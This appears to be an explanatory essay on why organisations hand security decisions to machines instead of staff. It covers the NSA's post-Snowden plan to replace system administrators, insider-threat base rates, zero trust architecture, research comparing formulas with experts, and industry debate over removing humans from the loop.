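# Why organisations trust machines over their own staff in security decisions, and what follows when people are removed

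## What it means for an organisation to trust a machine over its staff

Organisations that guard secrets, money, computer networks or weapons must decide many times a day whom to let in, what to let out and whom to suspect. Employees once made nearly all of these decisions. Machines now make many of them, and some organisations have taken decisions away from employees because they consider the machine more reliable. The practice is older than artificial intelligence. A coded lock on a nuclear weapon, for example, stops its crew from arming it without a code from their superiors. Other examples are bank fraud filters, lie-detector tests for intelligence staff, and the AI systems that in 2026 approve or refuse actions on a computer network.

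### One file, three arrangements

An engineer at a firm that makes aircraft parts, for example, wants to copy a restricted drawing onto a USB stick and take it to a supplier. The firm could handle this in three ways. In the first, he asks the records officer, who knows him and knows that the supplier signed a contract last month. She calls the project manager if she has doubts, then says yes or no. In the second, a program scans the drawing first and puts a warning on her screen, but she still decides. In the third, he plugs in the stick and a program checks the file against a set of rules. The program then allows or blocks the copy, and nobody else learns of it unless they read the log.

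Software for the last arrangement is an ordinary commercial product. Microsoft's *Learn about Endpoint data loss prevention* describes a program that monitors what employees do with sensitive files on their computers. When someone copies a protected file to a USB device, the program can block the copy, warn the user, or allow the copy and record it, depending on the customer's settings. The record includes the user, the file name, the time and the device's serial number. Proofpoint's *Prevention Rules Supported Actions*, which covers a similar product, lists a softer setting in which the program asks the user for a justification but does not stop the copy. A firm that buys such software therefore still has to choose how much of the decision to hand over to it.

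This is a security decision, whoever makes it, because it is a choice to allow, block, accuse, disclose or attack in order to protect something of value from an adversary or a dishonest insider. It is also a critical task if failure would cause serious harm that is hard to reverse. Controlling access to the design of a missile's guidance unit qualifies, because nobody can call back a copy once a rival has it, but controlling access to a drawing of a seat bracket probably doesn't. A wrongful refusal usually delays the engineer by an afternoon, though it could do much more harm during an emergency repair.

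The firm has the rule because of the insider threat, the danger that someone with legitimate access misuses it, on purpose or by mistake. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is just as broad and counts complacent and unintentional acts as well as malicious ones. It covers an engineer who leaves the stick on a train, an engineer who sells the drawing, and the records officer. This makes security different from most other fields in which people compare human and machine judgement. The program might replace the records officer as the judge, but the firm also bought it to guard against its staff, including the records officer, whereas a radiologist whose readings compete with those of an image-analysis program is not a suspect.

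Machines can be insiders too. CISA added guidance on artificial intelligence to its insider threat guide on 9 September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) links the revision to the rapid growth in AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) inside company networks. Security Magazine counts such agents as insiders. A program that can open every restricted drawing to protect it has wider access than any single engineer, so a firm that moves the decision from the officer to the program is trusting one insider instead of another.

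### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and officials describe how far people take part in an automated decision by where they stand in relation to the "loop", or decision cycle. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action, like the records officer with the warning on her screen. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can intervene, like an analyst who sees blocked copies on a dashboard and can release them. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part while the system acts.

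These terms have a weakness that matters for any claim that a person "remains in control". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), written by a US Army lawyer, argues that the Department of Defense should stop judging AI by them, first because a person's position depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car's distance from the one ahead, is in the loop if the loop means driving the car, but on the loop if it means only keeping the distance. People also disagree about the terms when they discuss weapons. DiNapoli cites a former NATO secretary general who considers a person out of the loop if they give only the initial order.

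The same problem arises with the file copy. If the loop covers only the check on one drawing, the last arrangement has no human in it. If the loop also includes the administrator who wrote the rule, there is a human in it, although she wrote the rule in March and has never heard of the engineer. DiNapoli also objects that the terms set no minimum for what the human has to contribute. An officer who approves four hundred requests in a morning without reading them is in the loop by definition. He grants that the terms may work for a single decision with clear boundaries, which is how they are useful here, provided that we first specify which decision the loop covers.

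### Misses and false alarms

A firm that calls its software more reliable than its records officer is making a claim about two kinds of error: misses, which let harmful cases through, and false alarms, which stop or accuse harmless ones. Anyone who screens cases, with or without a machine, can reduce one kind by accepting more of the other. For example, a firm that blocks all copying of its drawings keeps them in the building but leaves its suppliers with nothing to work from. How bad the trade-off is depends heavily on the base rate, the share of harmful cases among all those to be screened.

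US agencies screen employees with the polygraph, which records bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (Fienberg, 2002) is a scientific review of the practice that uses the example of a hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. If the agency sets the test to catch 80 percent of the spies, two spies pass and about 1,600 people fail, and the agency then has to work out which eight of them are spies. If it sets the test so that only about 40 innocent people fail, it catches two spies and misses eight.

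Those figures make the polygraph look better than it is, because the full review, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), assumed a higher accuracy for this example than examiners can expect in the field. The review also calculated how the base rate affects the results of the same test, set to catch half of the people who lie. Someone who fails has an 81 percent chance of being deceptive among criminal suspects of whom half are guilty, but a 0.4 percent chance among employees of whom one in 1,000 is deceptive. The National Research Council cautions against taking its exact numbers literally, since they rest on a simplified statistical model, but it expects the orders of magnitude to hold for the polygraph and any other check of similar accuracy.

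The same arithmetic applies to copy requests. If 10 requests in 10,000 come from thieves, and a program is about as accurate as the test in the example, most of the requests it blocks will come from honest engineers. The same is true of the records officer if she has only suspicion to go on. Because requests from thieves are so rare, the percentage of correct decisions is also nearly worthless as a measure of reliability. A program that allowed every copy would be right 9,990 times out of 10,000 and would never stop a thief.

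### Trust and reliance

Trust is the belief that a person or system will do what is needed. Reliance is acting on its output, with or without that belief. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See of how people work with automatic equipment, makes nearly the same distinction. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In this account, beliefs about a machine lead to an attitude, the attitude to an intention, and the intention to an act. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the act, and other factors can stop the first from leading to the second. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

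The benefit of trusting a machine depends on how well that trust matches what the machine can do. Lee and See call this match calibration, and they give examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automatic navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers, which reduced the benefit the equipment could have brought.

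Psychologists have studied two related errors in experiments. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because it raised no alarm, when better evidence was available. The records officer commits it if she refuses the drawing because the program flagged it, even though the signed release is on her desk. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is correct or more reliable than the alternative. She commits it if the program once flagged the canteen menu as secret and she has dismissed even its correct warnings ever since.

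### Where an organisation's trust shows

All of that concerns one person's judgement. A firm has no attitudes in this sense, only managers who have them and may well disagree, so its trust is easier to infer from what it pays for and what it enforces.

Spending is an ambiguous sign of trust. If the firm buys a better scanner instead of hiring a second records officer, it may have done so only because the scanner was cheaper. Staffing decisions are better evidence because they are harder to undo. The firm can change its mind about the program while it still employs the officer, but if it dismisses her, as the US National Security Agency planned in 2013 to do with most of its system administrators, it has to rely on the machine for the decision.

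Default settings determine what happens when nobody has looked at a file. Microsoft's product has a feature that can block outgoing copies of a file until the program has finished checking it, and a separate setting controls what happens if the check never finishes. The customer also chooses which employees the feature covers, and the program only records what the others do. Somebody at the firm must therefore decide, before any incident, whether the engineer gets his copy if the check fails, and whose copies can leave unchecked.

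A firm can also trust a machine over its staff when it weighs evidence. Suppose the engineer denies having copied the drawing, but the log lists his name, the time and the serial number of a USB stick. The firm can treat the log as a reason to find out who else had used his computer, or it can treat the log as proof and leave him to disprove it. The second is a much stronger form of trust in the machine over the engineer than blocking a copy.

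Punishment may matter most, since staff learn from it quickly. If the officer releases a drawing against the program's warning and a competitor gets hold of it, she may lose her job. If she instead obeys a mistaken warning and withholds the drawing, the supplier may work from an old one and make the wrong part. A firm that punishes the first mistake and overlooks the second gives her a strong reason to follow every warning, whatever she thinks of the program. An observer could easily mistake her compliance for confidence in the software.

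### Reliance on a system that staff distrust

Her case shows how an organisation can rely on a machine that its own staff do not believe in. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, explain this gap with a further term, authority, meaning the decision rights and the expectation of compliance that an organisation attaches to a machine's output. Employees may have to follow a system they distrust, or may trust its advice without accepting that it should bind them. Their example is a program that recommends how to share out work. The same program can be set up so that staff can question the recommendation and a manager decides, or so that the recommendation becomes the default and anyone who departs from it has to justify doing so.

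Staff who distrust the program and managers who rely on it may both be reasonable, because they see different errors. The records officer deals with the false alarms and the engineers they annoy, but she seldom learns of a miss, because misses tend to go unnoticed. Her managers hear little about the false alarms but must answer to the customer if a design is stolen. They may also discount what she tells them. If the firm installed the program partly to check on its staff, her complaints about it can look self-serving even when they are accurate.

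Managers need not believe the machine is accurate either. Fienberg's committee at the National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to justify the federal government's reliance on it for screening employees. It also accepted indirect evidence that the test may deter violations and draw out confessions, so long as the people who take it believe that it works. Some agencies, including the Department of Energy, appeared to the committee to set the test so that few people failed. That setting will miss most serious offenders, and it deters less if employees find out about it. An agency could sensibly keep an inaccurate test to deter violations and draw out confessions. But its leaders may come to believe in the test themselves and relax other precautions, which the committee counted among the dangers to national security.

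An organisation's preference for a machine is thus poor evidence that the machine is better. Sometimes it is better, and then staff who resist it do harm. The preference may reflect a sound judgement about reliability, or it may have other causes, such as cost, fear of blame or a recent betrayal by one employee. To judge reliability soundly, the aircraft-parts firm would need to know how often the officer alone, the program alone and the officer advised by the program miss bad requests or raise false alarms, on the same requests and at a realistic base rate. Some of those requests would have to come from people who know how the program works and are trying to get past it. Organisations do not always wait for such figures. By 2002 federal agencies were testing tens of thousands of people a year with the polygraph, and Fienberg's committee found almost no evidence of how accurate it was in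 realistic security screening.

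## How employees come to be treated as a security risk

In June 2013 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, learned that Edward Snowden, a contractor's employee with authorised access, had copied a large part of its secrets. Snowden was a system administrator, one of the technicians who run an organisation's computers and can therefore open and move files that other users cannot. In August the agency's director, General Keith Alexander, announced that machines would replace nearly all of its administrators. He gave his reasons in public, and government auditors later examined what the agency had done, so the case shows unusually clearly how one betrayal can lead an organisation to distrust a whole category of staff.

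### The plan to replace the administrators

At a conference in New York on 8 August 2013, Alexander announced that the NSA would cut its number of system administrators by 90 percent, HuffPost reported. In June he had told Congress that the agency had about 1,000 of them, most of them contractors according to The Washington Times (2013), so about 100 would remain. He said the NSA had put people to work moving data, securing networks and "doing things that machines are probably better at doing", and promised to replace them with a "thin virtual cloud structure". Nextgov's *NSA Will Replace Potential Snowdens With Computers* noted that he gave few details, and neither Nextgov nor HuffPost reported any figures from him on how often administrators or machines made mistakes.

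His main reason was access. "At the end of the day it's all about trust," he told the audience, and people who misuse that trust can do huge damage. ITPro's *NSA to axe 90 per cent of system administrators* summarised the argument: fewer people with access to sensitive information means fewer leaks. This argument holds even if the machines do the job no better than people did. Suppose each administrator has a one in 10,000 chance of turning against the agency in a given year. With 1,000 administrators, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10 percent a year, and with 100 it is about 1 percent. The agency would lose some of this benefit if the remaining 100 received wider access than before, because a single traitor could then take more.

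The agency would probably have automated much of this work anyway. Alexander said that the agency had started the project before Snowden's leaks and had since given it a higher priority. AFCEA's *Committed to Cloud Computing* quotes Lonny Anderson, then the NSA's chief information officer, as saying that the leaks had "reinforced the need to move to the cloud". By then the NSA had been using cloud computing for more than 18 months, pooling data and processing on shared machines.

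Cost is also a plausible motive, though not a documented one, since Alexander did not present the loss of 900 administrators as a saving, at least in press accounts of his speech. The intelligence agencies had announced their common computing system in 2011, a few days after the Director of National Intelligence announced budget cuts of more than $10 billion, up to half of which were to come from information technology. AFCEA lists lower operating costs among the system's expected benefits. A manager who already wanted the new system for its speed and price would have found the leak a convenient argument for it, so Alexander's announcement is weak evidence that anyone had compared the machines with the staff and found the machines more reliable.

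The cut was also rather poorly matched to the leak. SBS's *Comment*, a 2013 article by Shane Harris for Foreign Policy, reports Anderson's account that Snowden could open most of what he took because of his top-secret clearance, which thousands of other employees also held. He needed an administrator's privileges to access only a small part of it. The privileges mattered more when he removed the files, because an ordinary user could not have copied them off the network. His job was to move documents to another part of the network, where the agency would tag them to track who read them, so the NSA could see him moving files and had no reason to think it odd. Dismissing most of the administrators would have removed many of the people who could copy files off the network, while leaving thousands of employees with access to most of the material he took.

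Alan Kessler, the head of a data security company, made a related objection in Dark Reading's *NSA Cuts 90% Of System Admin Jobs* (2013). He argued that the important thing is how much an administrator can see, "because it only takes one", and that administrators can maintain a system without being able to read what is on it. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, doubted that the plan was feasible. In *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins* (2013), he asked whether any administrator believed that a machine could do 90 percent of his job. He predicted that an agency with so much computing power would still need thousands of administrators, some of whom would be whistleblowers. Yet he accepted the principle behind the plan, writing in *Protecting Against Leakers* that the best defence is to limit the number of people an organisation has to trust. He described Alexander's cut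 as a late attempt to do so.

### The two-person rule

Seven weeks before he promised to replace administrators with machines, Alexander had proposed adding people. *House Select Intelligence Committee Holds Hearing*, the transcript of a session on 18 June 2013, records him saying that the agency was working on a two-person rule for administrators and on a way to block people from taking information out. Under such a rule, nobody with special access works alone, so a thief needs either an accomplice or an inattentive partner.

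Anderson described the procedure a year later to Welna (2014), in *NSA Implementing Fix To Prevent Snowden-Like Security Breach*. An administrator enters the machine room with a colleague. He needs a key issued by someone else to open a rack of equipment, and he has to call yet another person to change the operating software. According to AFCEA's article, the agency was also setting up a two-stage process on the network that would log every administrative action and stop an administrator from acting alone. Anyone who can walk up to the hardware can bypass such a control, so the agency wanted pairs of people in the machine rooms to protect the software.

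Schneier estimates that two-person control can double personnel costs, and Anderson conceded to Welna that if staff had to monitor one another continuously, "We'd bring the agency to its knees". The rule also conflicts with the other plan, because an agency with 100 administrators at sites around the world would have trouble finding each of them a qualified partner at short notice. An unqualified partner may watch a theft without recognising it.

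Bill Binney, a former technical director at the NSA, thought the approach was crazy. He told Welna that in 1992 or 1993 he had proposed a program to monitor every keystroke on the agency's computers. Unlike a human partner, he said, the program would never fall asleep. His colleagues rejected it because they did not want anyone watching them work. Binney believed the program would have caught Snowden at once, but Anderson disagreed. Neither man could prove his point, though Snowden's job gives Anderson some support. Snowden was an administrator with orders to copy the files, so a record of his keystrokes would have shown him copying them as assigned.

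### What the auditors found

After the leak, the NSA drew up 40 measures called Secure-the-Net. Congress wanted to know whether they had worked, and the Department of Defense Inspector General then audited seven of them in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). Two relate directly to Alexander's plan. One was to reduce the number of users with privileged access, meaning permission to configure and operate systems beyond normal use. The other was to reduce the number of data transfer agents, the employees who may use removable media such as USB sticks to move data on or off a system.

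The Department of Defense Inspector General concluded that the NSA had not reduced its number of privileged users. Before the Snowden leak, the agency did not know how many it had, and officials said they had kept the count in a spreadsheet they no longer had. Between July and September 2013, the agency removed privileged access from one group of users and made them apply by email to get it back. It then re-enrolled users, which gave it its first proper count. The auditors said the agency should have made reductions from that count, but it had instead presented the count itself as a reduction. From then until May 2016, the number rose steadily.

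The agency's list of data transfer agents had become corrupted in the months before the leak. In early 2014 officials made everyone apply again. They received fewer requests than their own unsupported estimate of the old total, and declared the task complete. The number of approved agents grew for the next 12 months.

These findings are hard to reconcile with a cut of 90 percent. Anderson's 2013 claim, in Harris's article, that the agency had already cut the number of people with privileged access by 30 percent is also unsupported, because the auditors repeatedly asked for records from before and after the purge and never received any. However, the auditors did not test Alexander's figure. The government blacked out the counts before releasing their report, and privileged users may include people who are not system administrators, so the agency could have cut administrators and still granted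 more privileged access. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) did report that the NSA had culled its administrators. The audit supports the narrower claim that the agency took privileged access away from users who did not need it, but no public evidence shows that machines replaced 900 people.

The NSA did somewhat better on the two-person rule, which the auditors rated as partly in place, but at three of the four sites they visited they found unlocked server racks inside the protected rooms. The agency also had not fully installed the technology meant to monitor privileged users, the part of the programme closest to Alexander's promise. A senior official told the auditors that the agency had been more concerned with taking action than with assessing specific risks. The NSA's management replied that it had acted fast because the danger was urgent, that nobody could eliminate the insider threat, and that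 its progress was "a good news story".

Nextgov's *NSA Hasn't Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) reported that, according to the NSA's inspector general, the agency had still not properly set up two-person controls in its data centres and equipment rooms. Defense One (2019) reported the same criticism six years after Snowden's leaks, and added that staff did not properly scan removable media for viruses.

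### Locks and screening for nuclear weapons

The Gazette's *U.S. overhauling intelligence access; wants to prevent another Snowden* (2013) reports that Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, compared the two-person rule officials had proposed to the procedures that safeguard nuclear weapons. Carter suggested that the Pentagon might watch intelligence workers as it watches nuclear staff. According to The Durango Herald, he said, "There is always some aberrant individual."

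The armed forces deal with that individual in two ways. One is a permissive action link, a coded lock built into the weapon. The crew can guard, move and maintain the weapon, but the lock interrupts the arming circuit until someone enters the right code, which the crew receives only with an authorised order. On many designs, repeated wrong entries disable the weapon. President Kennedy ordered such locks in June 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160, for the nuclear weapons that the United States had assigned to NATO commands. Both American and allied soldiers handled those weapons. The lock works the same way against a rebellious officer, a thief or an ally with plans of its own, so nobody has to identify the threat in advance.

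The second method is to judge the people. Under the Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program, officials review a person's medical and security records before allowing them to work with nuclear weapons. Supervisors then watch for problems such as heavy drinking or erratic behaviour, and can suspend anyone they have doubts about. These checks are still necessary when a weapon has a lock, because a crew member without the code can damage the weapon or help someone steal it, and a crew that has received the code can misuse it. People also still decide whether to attack, but the lock shifts that decision to the president and the officers who hold the codes. They must be trustworthy too, and the screening program doesn't cover the president.

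Even with nuclear weapons, the American government sometimes relied on people rather than locks. For most of the Cold War, its ballistic missile submarines carried no permissive action links, which prevent a weapon from being armed without a code. A submerged submarine is hard to reach by radio, and a crew that never received the code could not have retaliated after an attack. The navy instead relied on procedures that required several members of the crew to act together.

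A nuclear weapon is easier to lock than a computer network. In peacetime every attempt to arm the weapon should be refused, so the lock can block everyone for decades without disrupting legitimate work. The NSA's administrators needed access every working day, and a control for them has to allow thousands of requests while still detecting the one it should refuse.

### Access without assumed trust

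Many organisations now try to build such a control under the name of zero trust. The standard description is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-207. Older networks checked employees once, at login, and someone who had logged in from inside the building could often reach a wide range of files. Rose and colleagues instead assume that an attacker is already inside the network, and require a separate access decision for each resource.

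Suppose an engineer at a firm that makes aircraft parts tries one evening to open a restricted drawing from home, on a company laptop. His request first reaches a gateway that NIST calls the policy enforcement point, which controls access to the drawing. The gateway passes the request to the policy engine, which decides whether to allow it.

The policy engine collects evidence about the engineer and his laptop. For the engineer, this may include his account, his role, how he proved his identity, the time, his location and his past behaviour. For the laptop, it may include the software versions, any known security flaws, and whether the firm owns the machine. Other systems can supply reports of current attacks. The engine puts all this through what NIST calls a trust algorithm, together with the firm's policy on who may use the drawing and under what conditions. The engine then decides whether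 to grant, deny or revoke access, and logs the decision.

Another component, the policy administrator (a program, despite its name), carries out the decision. If access is approved, it issues a temporary credential and tells the gateway to open a connection. If not, it tells the gateway to keep the connection shut. The gateway keeps monitoring the session and can end it if, for example, the laptop starts to behave strangely. Permission to open one drawing does not carry over to other files.

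According to SecurityWeek, some trust algorithms grant access only if a request meets every criterion on a list, while others add up a score. Suppose the firm requires 80 points for a restricted drawing, and gives 40 for a secure login, 30 for an up-to-date company laptop and 20 for normal working hours. The engineer scores 90 at ten in the morning and 70 at nine in the evening, so the program refuses him the drawing it gave him that morning, whereas the records officer would have asked why he was working late.

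Algorithms can also be singular or contextual. A singular algorithm assesses each request by itself, which is fast but can miss an attacker who stays within a user's normal role. A contextual algorithm also takes the user's recent activity into account and can detect an unusual pattern. Either kind would have had difficulty detecting Snowden, because he held the right clearance and routinely moved large numbers of documents. Such a system could have stopped him only if someone had already written a rule requiring separate approval for copying to removable media.

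Zero trust removes the presumption that anybody or anything inside the network is safe. Although the name suggests a judgement on employees, Rose and colleagues apply the principle to devices and programs as well, so a laptop inside head office is trusted no more than one in a hotel. People still set the policy, and others maintain the systems that supply the evidence. Rose and colleagues list subversion of the decision process among the threats to such a design. An administrator who can edit the rules can give himself access, so the firm still has to trust the kind of administrators Alexander wanted to do without.

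### Five suspects among 10,000

A zero-trust system refuses requests without labelling anyone dishonest. Many organisations also run software meant to identify dishonest employees from signs such as large downloads, odd hours or visits to unusual folders. Such employees are very rare, as the spies were in the polygraph example.

If an organisation has 10,000 staff, five of them malicious, and its software flags 95 percent of malicious employees and 1 percent of honest ones, it will flag on average 4.75 malicious employees and about 100 honest ones. The security office receives a list of about 105 names, and each person on it has about a 4.5 percent chance of being malicious. A manager who has heard that the software is "95 percent accurate" may assume that each person on the list is almost certainly malicious.

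The list is still useful because it narrows the search from 10,000 people to 105 and probably misses no more than one of the five. The harm depends on what the organisation does next. If an investigator quietly checks each name against other evidence, 100 honest people may never know they were on it. If the organisation suspends everyone on the list, it punishes about 21 honest employees for each guilty one.

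For half the people on the list to be guilty, false alarms would have to fall from one in 100 honest employees to about one in 2,100, with no loss in detection. A second, equally accurate test of the 105 suspects could also shorten the list enough if its errors were independent of the first one's. It would clear all but one of the honest employees and keep four or five of the guilty. But independent errors are difficult to get. Any program that examines the same login times will flag an engineer who works at night because of a sick child.

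If the software runs every month and its errors fall at random, about 1,140 honest employees, or more than 11 percent, will appear on the list at least once in a year. In practice errors cluster, so fewer people would come under suspicion, but the same people would do so repeatedly.

Vague warning signs add to the false alarms. Dark Reading's 2013 article cites training material from a US defence agency that suggested watching an employee who "speaks openly of unhappiness with U.S. foreign policy". Thousands of loyal staff must fit that description. Employees may also learn to keep such opinions to themselves, which would make the sign useless for catching a careful spy.

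### Are people the weakest link?

Most security failures do not involve an employee who means harm. Security professionals often call people the weakest link because employees choose poor passwords, click on fraudulent emails and send files to the wrong address. The statistics seem to support them. eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that people contributed to 62 percent of the breaches in the latest annual study by Verizon, the US telecommunications company. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers incidents between November 2024 and October 2025. Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) gives a figure of about 60 percent for the previous edition.

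Verizon calls this share the "human element", and it covers much more than carelessness. According to the 2025 breakdown, as reproduced by DomainTools, abuse of login credentials played a part in 32 percent of breaches, social actions such as deceptive emails in 23 percent, errors in 14 percent, and an employee's interaction with malicious software in 7 percent. The categories overlap, so they add up to more than 60. The largest includes cases in which a criminal used a stolen password whose owner may have done nothing wrong. None of the four is deliberate theft by an employee, so the figure doesn't measure the danger Alexander had in mind.

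The figure also doesn't show that people are weaker than machines. In the 2026 edition, 31 percent of breaches began with a software flaw, more than began with stolen passwords. People wrote that software and other people failed to fix it in time, but Verizon's category leaves them out. The category could cover nearly every breach if it included them, or very few if it were limited to breaches that a competent employee with reasonable rules would have prevented. The figure leaves out every attack that an alert employee stopped, because a failed attack isn't a breach.

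Anne Adams and Angela Sasse's *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999) challenged the usual view that careless employees are to blame for poor password security. It drew on 139 questionnaires about password use and interviews with 30 employees at two organisations. Many of the employees broke the rules, but Adams and Sasse traced much of this to the rules themselves. An organisation would require a different password for each system, forbid real words, and demand a new password every month. Employees could not remember them all, so they wrote them down or changed only the last digit each time. The security department took this for carelessness and tightened the rules, which gave people even more to remember. Adams and Sasse estimated that employees could cope with at most four or five unrelated passwords.

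They also found that security departments told staff very little about actual threats, on the principle that people should know only what they need to. Employees guessed instead, and some assumed that nobody would bother to attack an account as unimportant as theirs. A department that regards its users as a risk may therefore withhold the information that would reduce that risk.

The study of 1990s password use was small and relied on self-reports, but its main recommendation has held up well. In 2017 NIST advised organisations to stop forcing people to change passwords at fixed intervals unless there was evidence that someone had stolen them. But better rules reduce mistakes and do little about malice, so no change to the NSA's password policy would have stopped Snowden.

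Whether errors come from careless people or unworkable rules matters to an organisation that wants to replace its staff. If carelessness is the cause, removing the people removes the errors. But if the rules are unworkable, the organisation can often get the same benefit more cheaply by changing them, and a machine that enforces the old ones will lock out honest employees until they find a way around it. The auditors who found the open server racks at the NSA, which could look like the work of careless technicians, also found that the agency had no guidance on how to manage the keys.

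## Why automated systems win the comparison with people

An organisation that distrusts its staff still needs a reason to expect better from a machine, and managers and scholars have suggested four. A machine may make fewer mistakes. It works faster than people, handles far more cases, and leaves results that others can test. Its decisions are easier to defend to suspicious outsiders. It also makes managers less dependent on skilled employees. The last two reasons don't concern how well the machine protects anything, so they could lead an organisation to install a machine that is worse than the people it replaces.

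### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book on two ways of predicting what a person will do, such as whether a prisoner on parole will offend again. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the two methods. In the clinical method, an expert thinks over the facts in a file informally and perhaps discusses them with colleagues. In the mechanical method, somebody puts the same facts into a fixed procedure, such as an equation, and accepts the result. A clerk can do this without a computer. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two methods, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the experts.

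In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about human health and behaviour with mechanical ones. On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10 percent more accurate. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and the experts did substantially better in only 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two performed about equally well, which still favours the mechanical method if it costs less than the expert.

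One reason for this result is consistency. An equation gives the same answer to the same file every time, whereas a records officer may refuse a request on Friday afternoon that she would have allowed on Monday morning. She may give too much weight to a vivid detail, such as a colleague's recent arrest, and too little to the base rate. Experts seem to be better at collecting information than at combining it. An officer who phones the project manager may well learn something useful, but on this evidence she would often do better to enter it into a formula than to weigh it herself.

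Meehl allowed for one important exception. If a formula that is right most weeks predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. A signed contract with a new supplier might be a similar exception if the program that checks the drawings has no field for it. But experts tend to find such exceptions too often, and then overruling the formula does more harm than good.

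The evidence applies only partly to security. Patients and students seldom study a formula to defeat it, but a thief has every reason to. Predictive formulas also need past cases with known outcomes. A hospital eventually learns which patients recovered, whereas a firm may never learn which of its drawings reached a competitor. If the firm builds its formula from the thefts it caught, the formula may work well against clumsy thieves but badly against careful ones. The 10 percent advantage is therefore not an estimate for access control or spy-catching, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who assumes that an experienced officer must be better than a simple rule.

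### Speed, scale and proof

Security chiefs who want to take people out of the loop talk more about speed than accuracy. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) reports what several of them said in March 2026 at RSAC, a large annual computer security conference. Francis deSouza, who runs the security products business at Google Cloud, said that the idea of human-led defence was "long gone". In his view, a person in the loop is too slow for many defensive tasks when the attacker uses AI agents.

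This argument is strong wherever damage happens faster than people can respond. If an intruder's program needs two minutes to copy a customer database and an analyst needs ten to understand the alert and respond, even excellent judgement won't prevent the theft. The argument is much weaker for an engineer who wants to copy a drawing, because waiting an hour for an answer only delays him by an hour.

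Emma Smith, Vodafone's chief information security officer, gave two other reasons. She said security teams rely more on technical, automated controls "that we can prove over time" than on controls that depend on human behaviour. She therefore did not see a human in the loop as a long-term solution, certainly not for operations at scale. An officer who spends 30 seconds on each request would need about 8,300 hours to handle a million requests, which is more than four years of full-time work.

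Her point about proof may be the best of the three. A firm can run 10,000 old requests through a program, change one rule, and run them again to see which answers change. It can't do this with the records officer, who would get tired, remember some of the requests and know she was taking a test. But a good result covers only the kinds of request in the sample, and attackers keep inventing new kinds.

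PayPal has already acted on such arguments. Its security chief, Shaun Khalfan, said that the company had given up human-led defence in "some high-confidence use cases" to respond at the speed of AI. PayPal seems to have begun with decisions it considered easy, a more modest step than deSouza's remark implies. DeSouza also has a commercial interest, since Google Cloud sells security software. Smith and Khalfan are responsible for defending their own companies, so their opinions deserve more weight, but IT Brew quotes no error rates for machines or people from any of the three.

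Others at the conference disagreed with Smith and deSouza. Erez Yalon, head of security research at Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding flaws in software, said that many organisations don't have good enough security even to take on more employees, so they aren't ready to let AI control it. David Boda, the security chief of Nationwide Building Society, a British mortgage lender and savings institution, disagreed mainly about timing. He said he wouldn't let an AI agent lead his defences today, but that it was his job to make this possible in future because organised crime will use the same technology.

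Randall Degges of Snyk, another security software company, proposed a test for when to remove people. A company would log every decision its AI makes and have a person review whether they would have made the same one. It would calculate a score from these reviews, and as the score approached 100 percent, people would feel confident letting the AI work alone. The test at least provides a measurement, and the NSA offered none for its plan to replace administrators. But it has a serious flaw, which becomes clear when the errors are quantified.

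### Decisions that officials can defend

A manager also has to explain decisions to regulators, customers and courts, who may not trust her. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials and professionals turn to numbers and fixed rules mainly because of this kind of pressure. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) makes the same argument more briefly. Professionals may use their judgement if the public trusts them, but otherwise they must show their calculations, so strict rules are often a sign that a profession is politically weak.

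In one of his examples, some leaders of the American accounting profession argued in the 1920s and 1930s that figures alone often mislead, and that investors would be better off relying on an accountant's judgement. They largely lost the argument. Regulators feared that investors would lose confidence in company accounts without standard categories, and the accountants had to set up their own standards board to stop a government agency from dictating everything to them.

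The US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways, had a similar experience. From 1936, a federal law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before building it. Railways and electricity companies, which disliked competition from public works, sent representatives to congressional hearings to attack the figures. The Corps won most of these disputes but found it increasingly hard to defend its discretion. It also fought with another federal agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, over which should build a large dam on the Kings River in California. The two agencies' methods of measuring benefits gave contradictory answers. The quarrel lasted more than a decade, and officials concluded that only uniform methods could prevent another.

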